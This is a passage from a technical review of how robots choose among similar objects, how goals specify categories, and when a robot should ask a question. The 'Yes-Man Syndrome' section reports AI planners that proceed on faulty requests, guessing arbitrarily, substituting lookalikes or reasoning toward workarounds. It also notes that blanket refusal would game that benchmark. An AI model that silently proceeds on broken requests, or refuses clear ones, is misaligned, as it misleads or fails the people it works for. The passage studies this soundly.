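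The delay depends on how often the large models run. Lee and colleagues' method takes 0.26 seconds at the start and then adds 0.02 seconds to each 0.20-second step. OBEYED-VLA with π0 takes 0.78 seconds per cycle, compared with 0.15 seconds for π0 alone. After Vo and colleagues ran some parts in parallel and called the VLM only when the scene changed, a complete task took 29.8 seconds, 13% longer than with π0 alone.

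Supporters of end-to-end training can answer that a chain of modules is fragile. Stone and colleagues criticize older systems for this, because a small error in locating an object can ruin the grasp. MOO is a compromise because its policy still receives the whole image and trains with the detector's real mistakes, so it can learn to correct some of them. Hiding the rest of the scene removes that possibility. It also hides obstacles, so OBEYED-VLA's policy can't steer around a bottle that the software has erased from the image.

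A single network can also learn to choose the object. LingBot-VA and π0.5 learned to follow colours from demonstrations that left other policies with fixed preferences. Vo and colleagues suggest using their pipeline's masks to train a VLA to find the target internally, which would remove most of the delay. But they note that each time engineers adapt such a VLA to a new robot or room, they need data that preserves this ability, or fine-tuning may erode it again. A separate selector avoids this problem because it stays the same when the policy changes.

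*World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes the learned policy altogether. A general VLM chooses the object, previews a proposed grasp as a translucent image of the robot, and revises it before a conventional planner moves the arm. The system succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, the altered tasks on which ordinary VLAs often fail, and did better than the end-to-end VLAs in the comparison. When a small VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, took the general VLM's place, it succeeded in 1.7% of unfamiliar tasks before training on records of the system at work and 43.3% afterwards.

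None of these experiments compares a separate selector with an end-to-end policy trained on contrasting requests for different kinds of object in the same category. A fair test would train both on the same demonstrations, with fire engines and buses together on a tray, then ask each for a tram.

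## Stating which object is wanted, and when to ask

Even a robot that can tell objects of the same category apart has to work out how much choice a request gives it. "Bring something to cut with" allows a knife, a box cutter or a pair of scissors. "Bring the box cutter" may allow only the box cutter, though many people would accept a knife if there were no box cutter. Taking another object from the same category is a mistake only if the request rules it out. If the request doesn't make this clear, the robot has to guess or ask.

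### Requests that name a purpose

In *Robot Object Retrieval with Contextual Natural Language Queries*, Nguyen, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) built a system for requests of the first kind. They extracted verb-object pairs from Wikipedia, such as cut and cleaver, cut and hatchet, or contain and bucket, and kept 655. They used the verbs to make requests like "Hand me something to cut". The system compares the request's embedding with the embeddings of pictures of the objects, and the robot takes the closest match. Training matches "cut" with both the cleaver and the hatchet, so the system is designed to treat the two as interchangeable.

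In the tests, the system chose among five pictures, only one of which suited the verb. All the objects belonged to classes it had not trained on. It was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 78% for people. When the requests also contained unfamiliar nouns, it was right 53% of the time. Since each test had only one suitable object, the results don't show how the system chooses when several would do.

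Nguyen and colleagues consider the freedom to substitute objects an advantage. If the request is "Hand me a box cutter to cut" and the robot can't find a box cutter, it can bring a knife. But the speaker may have a reason for asking for a box cutter. It would be sensible for the robot to look for the named object first, use the stated purpose to choose a substitute only if that object is missing, and tell the person about the change. Their system turns the whole sentence into one embedding, so it has no separate rule that puts the named object first.

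### Goals that accept any member of a category

A planner needs the request in a stricter form, which must also specify which object is wanted. TiPToP's goals, such as On(a, b), refer to particular objects, but other goal languages also let *a* stand for any member of a category. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines household chores for simulated robots in one such language, BDDL, whose categories come from WordNet. A BDDL goal can name one object, such as "apple 1", or require that at least one, at least *n*, or all members of a category meet a condition. It can also pair the members of two categories.

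In one chore from BEHAVIOR's documentation, the robot fills four gift baskets with four candles, four cookies, four cheeses and four bows. The goal requires one of each in every basket, but any candle can go in any basket. There are 4! = 24 correct ways to distribute the candles, and 24⁴ = 331,776 to distribute everything. If the goal specified only one of these, the robot would fail for choosing any of the others, even though the differences don't matter.

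The same freedom causes errors when the category is too broad. Suppose someone asks for the fire engine to go in a box, and the software writes this goal:

there is a vehicle *v* such that Inside(*v*, box)

If a robot is asked for a toy fire engine but its goal says only "vehicle", the bus and the car also satisfy the goal. A planner looking for the shortest sequence of movements will take whichever vehicle is easiest to reach, and the software that checks the result will report success. Even a robot with perfect vision and a perfect grip could therefore deliver the wrong toy. Changing the goal to "truck" would exclude the bus and the car but still accept a pickup. The goal has to say "fire engine" to match the request, and if there are two fire engines, it has to name one of them.

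BEHAVIOR's software could expose this fault before the robot moves, because it "flattens" a goal into a list of the ways to satisfy it in the current scene. For the vehicle goal, a full list would have one entry for each of the three vehicles on the tray, and anyone reading it would see that the bus would satisfy the goal.

According to BEHAVIOR's *Important Concepts*, a benchmark task can ask for a broad category, and the simulator can fill it with an object from any narrower category within it. A task that calls for fruit may contain an apple in one run and a banana in the next. This adds variety, but a goal written for "fruit" doesn't test whether a robot can tell an apple from a banana.

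At the other end, the hierarchy has a lowest level. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the collection to 1,000 chores and mapped objects to 2,964 lowest-level categories. Wall-mounted and standing sinks share one of these, so a goal can't specify a standing sink by category unless someone adds a new category. The hierarchy's branches also may not match everyday speech. BEHAVIOR files a toy car under "plaything", not "vehicle", so a robot told to put all the vehicles away would leave the toy car on the floor.

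### What a question is worth

If the request or the scene leaves room for doubt, the robot can ask. Suppose a wrong pick costs 10, a question costs 1, a right pick costs nothing, and the answer always settles the matter. If the robot's best candidate is right with probability *p*, picking it costs 10(1 − *p*) on average, and asking costs 1. The robot should therefore act when

10(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, that is, when *p* ≥ 0.9

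If a wrong pick has a penalty of *w* and a question has a penalty of *q*, the robot should act without asking when its confidence is at least 1 − *q*/*w*. If asking has a penalty of 1 and bringing the wrong toy has a penalty of 2, the threshold is 50%. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives a more dangerous example, in which someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. If a mistake there has a penalty of 1,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

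Here *p* is the probability that the person would accept the object, even if they would also accept others. A robot that can't tell the three toy vehicles apart has *p* = 1/3 when asked for the fire engine, so guessing carries an average penalty of 6.7. If the request is for "a vehicle", *p* is 1 and a question would only waste time. The same calculation covers partial substitutes. If bringing a knife instead of a box cutter carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot should bring the knife without asking.

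Asking helps only if the robot can use the answer. If it asks "Which vehicle?" and the person says "the fire engine", a robot that can't tell vehicles apart has learned nothing. Let *r* be the probability that the robot takes the right object after the answer. The expected penalty for asking is then 1 + 10(1 − *r*), and the robot should act without asking when *p* ≥ *r* − 0.1. For the robot that can't tell vehicles apart, *p* and *r* are both 1/3, so asking adds a penalty without improving its chance of taking the right object. It would do better to point at each toy in turn or show a picture of the objects, numbered, because understanding "number two" doesn't require knowing what a fire engine looks like.

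### Setting the threshold from past requests

The rule also requires calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the picks made with 90% confidence are right. A robot that reports 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time never asks, and its average penalty per request is 4 instead of the 1 for asking. A robot that reports 80% confidence but is right 98% of the time asks unnecessarily, taking a penalty of 1 when the average penalty for acting would have been 0.2.

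Similarity scores can easily make a robot overconfident when it chooses between lookalikes. Software often converts the scores into probabilities with the formula used in contrastive learning. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.03 over one other object becomes a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. If a shadow can shift the scores by 0.03, the robot can be 95% confident in an object that scored higher only because of the lighting.

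Ren and colleagues set the threshold from examples instead, with a method called conformal prediction. In their system, KnowNo, a language model reads a text description of the scene and the request, and proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a score between 0 and 1. The threshold comes from the following procedure:

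1. People collect *N* example requests and mark the correct option for each. The software records κ, which is 1 minus the score of the correct option.
2. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The software sorts the values of κ from low to high and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This value is *q̂*.
3. For a new request, the software keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − *q̂*.
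4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With 400 examples and ε = 0.15, *q̂* is the 341st value. Suppose it is 0.85, so the robot keeps only options that score at least 0.15. If the fire engine scores 0.70 and the bus 0.20, both remain and the robot asks which one the person wants. If they score 0.80 and 0.12, only the fire engine remains and the robot takes it.

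If the new request comes from the same source as the examples, the κ of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions among them. The probability that it falls within the first 341, so that the robot keeps the correct option, is at least 341/401, or just over 85%, however poor the scores are. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when that option is missing. The 85% guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold to make it hold, with 99% probability, for the set they actually collected.

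The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New requests must resemble the examples. A threshold set in a home with one toy vehicle may no longer hold once a second one arrives.
- The person must answer faithfully.
- The robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.
- The text description must identify the objects correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover a detector that labels both the fire engine and the bus "truck".

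A robot can also average 85% and still do poorly on particular kinds of object. If a tenth of all requests involve similar vehicles and the robot gets half of those right, it needs only 89% on the rest to reach that average. Engineers could avoid this by using examples that include same-category distractors to set a separate threshold.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots, one that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences and one that handled objects in an office kitchen. "Simple Set" keeps the highest-scoring options until their scores add up to a chosen total. The researchers tuned this total so that Simple Set planned as well as KnowNo. The figures are percentages.

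| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, no questions | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Toy food, KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Kitchen, no questions | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |

KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set for the same accuracy, but it still asked in two thirds of the kitchen tasks. If every incorrect plan counts as a wrong pick, the penalties used above (1 for a question and 10 for a wrong pick) would give KnowNo an average of about 2.0 per kitchen task, compared with 3.8 for a robot that never asks. A robot that always asked and always understood the answer would average only 1. An accuracy target of 85% is therefore too low when the penalty for a mistake is ten times that for a question.

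With the older language model GPT-3.5, KnowNo still reached its target for correct plans but had to ask in 86% of the kitchen tasks. A selector that merges vehicles should also ask nearly every time if engineers set the threshold from its own scores on trays of vehicles, because it would keep several vehicles as candidates for most requests. The rate of questions for each kind of object could therefore reveal merging. These experiments didn't test for it, as they mostly concerned preferences, positions, numbers and unclear references.

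### Planners that seldom ask

Without such a threshold, VLMs that plan for robots hardly ever ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6,069 requests about 1,250 pictures from robot datasets. Each request had a fault that should have stopped the robot. Some named an object that wasn't in the picture, and others fitted more than one object, such as "the wooden block" in a scene with several wooden blocks. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model declined or asked to have clarified.

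| Model | Named object missing | Several objects fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7 | 3.8 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 31.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 41.3 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7% of the requests for missing objects with no reasoning, but only 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning helps models construct workarounds.

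The low scores partly reflect the prompt, which told the models to describe how they would complete the task and didn't mention declining. When the researchers added a policy on when to decline, the rate of declining across all fault types rose from 18% to 91% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every request in the benchmark calls for declining, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The rule for when to ask also requires a test with clear requests, because questioning those has no benefit.

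Some of the guesses may also be harmless. If a person needs a wooden block and any of the blocks will do, taking the nearest one is better than asking. The 2.6% figure therefore shows that models rarely ask when several objects fit, but it does not measure how often their guesses would have annoyed anyone.

GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was choosing arbitrarily among possible targets. In another 90 cases, it substituted a lookalike, such as a toy apple when it couldn't identify a real one. The benchmark's missing objects weren't chosen for their resemblance to objects in the picture. A request for a fire engine when only a bus is there would probably be harder to decline than a request for a rubber duck. OBEYED-VLA usually left the wrong item alone when the requested object was missing, but its tests also mixed similar and dissimilar items.

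### What people leave unsaid

A robot that asked about every missing detail would ask many questions, because people often leave details out of instructions. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and had them write the instruction they would give another person. For tasks with one movement of an object, the average instruction had 9.1 words and mentioned 95% of the actions, objects and destinations. For tasks with three or more movements, it had 15.8 words and mentioned 74%. The share named directly, without relying on the scene, fell from 89% to 27%.

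A task with three movements has nine such details. By these averages, a speaker would state two or three of them, leave about four for the listener to work out from the scene, and omit two or three altogether. People might be more explicit with a robot than with another person, but they would have to know which details the robot needs.

Xu and Wu then measured how much each kind of gap lowers a policy's success rate. They ran π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks, and it succeeded in 38% of attempts when given full instructions. The table shows how far the success rate fell when they changed one aspect of the instruction. The last two rows cover smaller sets of tasks, and the drop is measured from the success rate with full instructions on those same tasks.

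| What the instruction gave | Example | Loss, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A description that depends on the scene | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 |
| The desired result, not the action | "All yellow objects should be in the left bin" | 4.5 |
| No object or destination | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 11.1 |
| Only the purpose | "I want the objects sorted by color" | 15.2 |
| Several objects under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
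| A description of the whole group | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |

Describing an object instead of naming it lowers performance only a little, which suggests that a robot need not ask about a detail just because the instruction doesn't state it directly. In one example, π0.5 put a banana in a bowl when told to put "the yellow fruit" in "the container". The category name "fruit" was enough because the colour narrowed it down. If a lemon were also on the table, the same words would fit two objects, and the average results don't show what the policy would do then.

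Giving a policy one movement at a time also helped. When Xu and Wu split complete instructions into separate commands, another policy, π0-FAST, went from 8.2% to 19.5% success on tasks with several movements. Software that splits requests this way can put the object's specific name in each command, or ask for it before the robot starts.

### Rewording a request without losing the noun

A policy can fail even when the request is complete, because it responds to particular words. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in 100% of attempts when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". The verb also mattered, since "fire up the stove" worked every time but "turn on the stove" worked only 6% of the time. On tasks from the policy's fine-tuning data, 44% of the pairs of phrases they compared differed clearly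 in success rate, compared with 5% on other tasks. This suggests that the policy had memorised phrases.

Specific names usually worked better than general ones. For the policy π0, "pepsi" beat "soda" by 39 percentage points, although "pepsi" didn't occur in its training data. Words such as "can", "drink" and "thing" also did badly. These tests measured whether the robot completed a task, not which of several cans it chose, so they don't rule out merging. For π0.5, Watts and Cui removed eight groups of phrases in which a broader noun had done worse and might have fitted more than one object. Those groups come closest to the problem of the fire engine and the bus.

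Their remedy is to reword each request before the robot moves. They scored thousands of phrases, had a language model summarise the results in 10 to 20 rules, and had another model apply the rules to new requests. On 12 tasks not used to make the rules, π0's success rate rose by about 4 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 16% to 27%. On familiar LIBERO tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 93.6% to 97.8%. All the tests were in simulation.

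Some of the rules preserve specific names, such as one that keeps "coke" and forbids "cola", "soda" or just "can". Others replace a word that wasn't in the training data with one that was, such as "hot plate" with "stove". That works when both words refer to the same appliance, but in a kitchen with a stove and a separate hot plate, the new request names the wrong one. The model that applies the rules doesn't receive images of the scene, though it gets notes from a VLM that does.

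Rewording without such rules can remove the object's name. *RL²-VLA* (2026) lists a VLM's eight rewordings of a request to put a carrot on a plate, three of which say "vegetable" instead of "carrot". In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), a deliberately awkward test instruction replaces "redbull can" with "energy can". None of a VLM's eight rewordings of that instruction, which include "the blue can" and "the energy drink", restores the brand. That paper's method chooses among rewordings and movements at every step. When Watts and Cui tested it on π0 with everyday phrasings, success was 22.8%, compared with 26.0% for the original requests.

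A rewording is safe if it fits exactly the same objects in the scene as the original request. "Vegetable" can replace "carrot" when the carrot is the only vegetable on the table. If a policy has learned "truck" but not "fire engine", software can substitute "truck" when the other toy vehicles on the tray are a bus and a car, but not when there is also a pickup. With a pickup present, the software could try "the truck with the ladder", mark the fire engine in the image, or ask the person. This check requires a VLM that can distinguish the fire engine from the pickup. If the VLM can't, the software should keep the original name, because the person's choice of words may be the only information about which toy they want.
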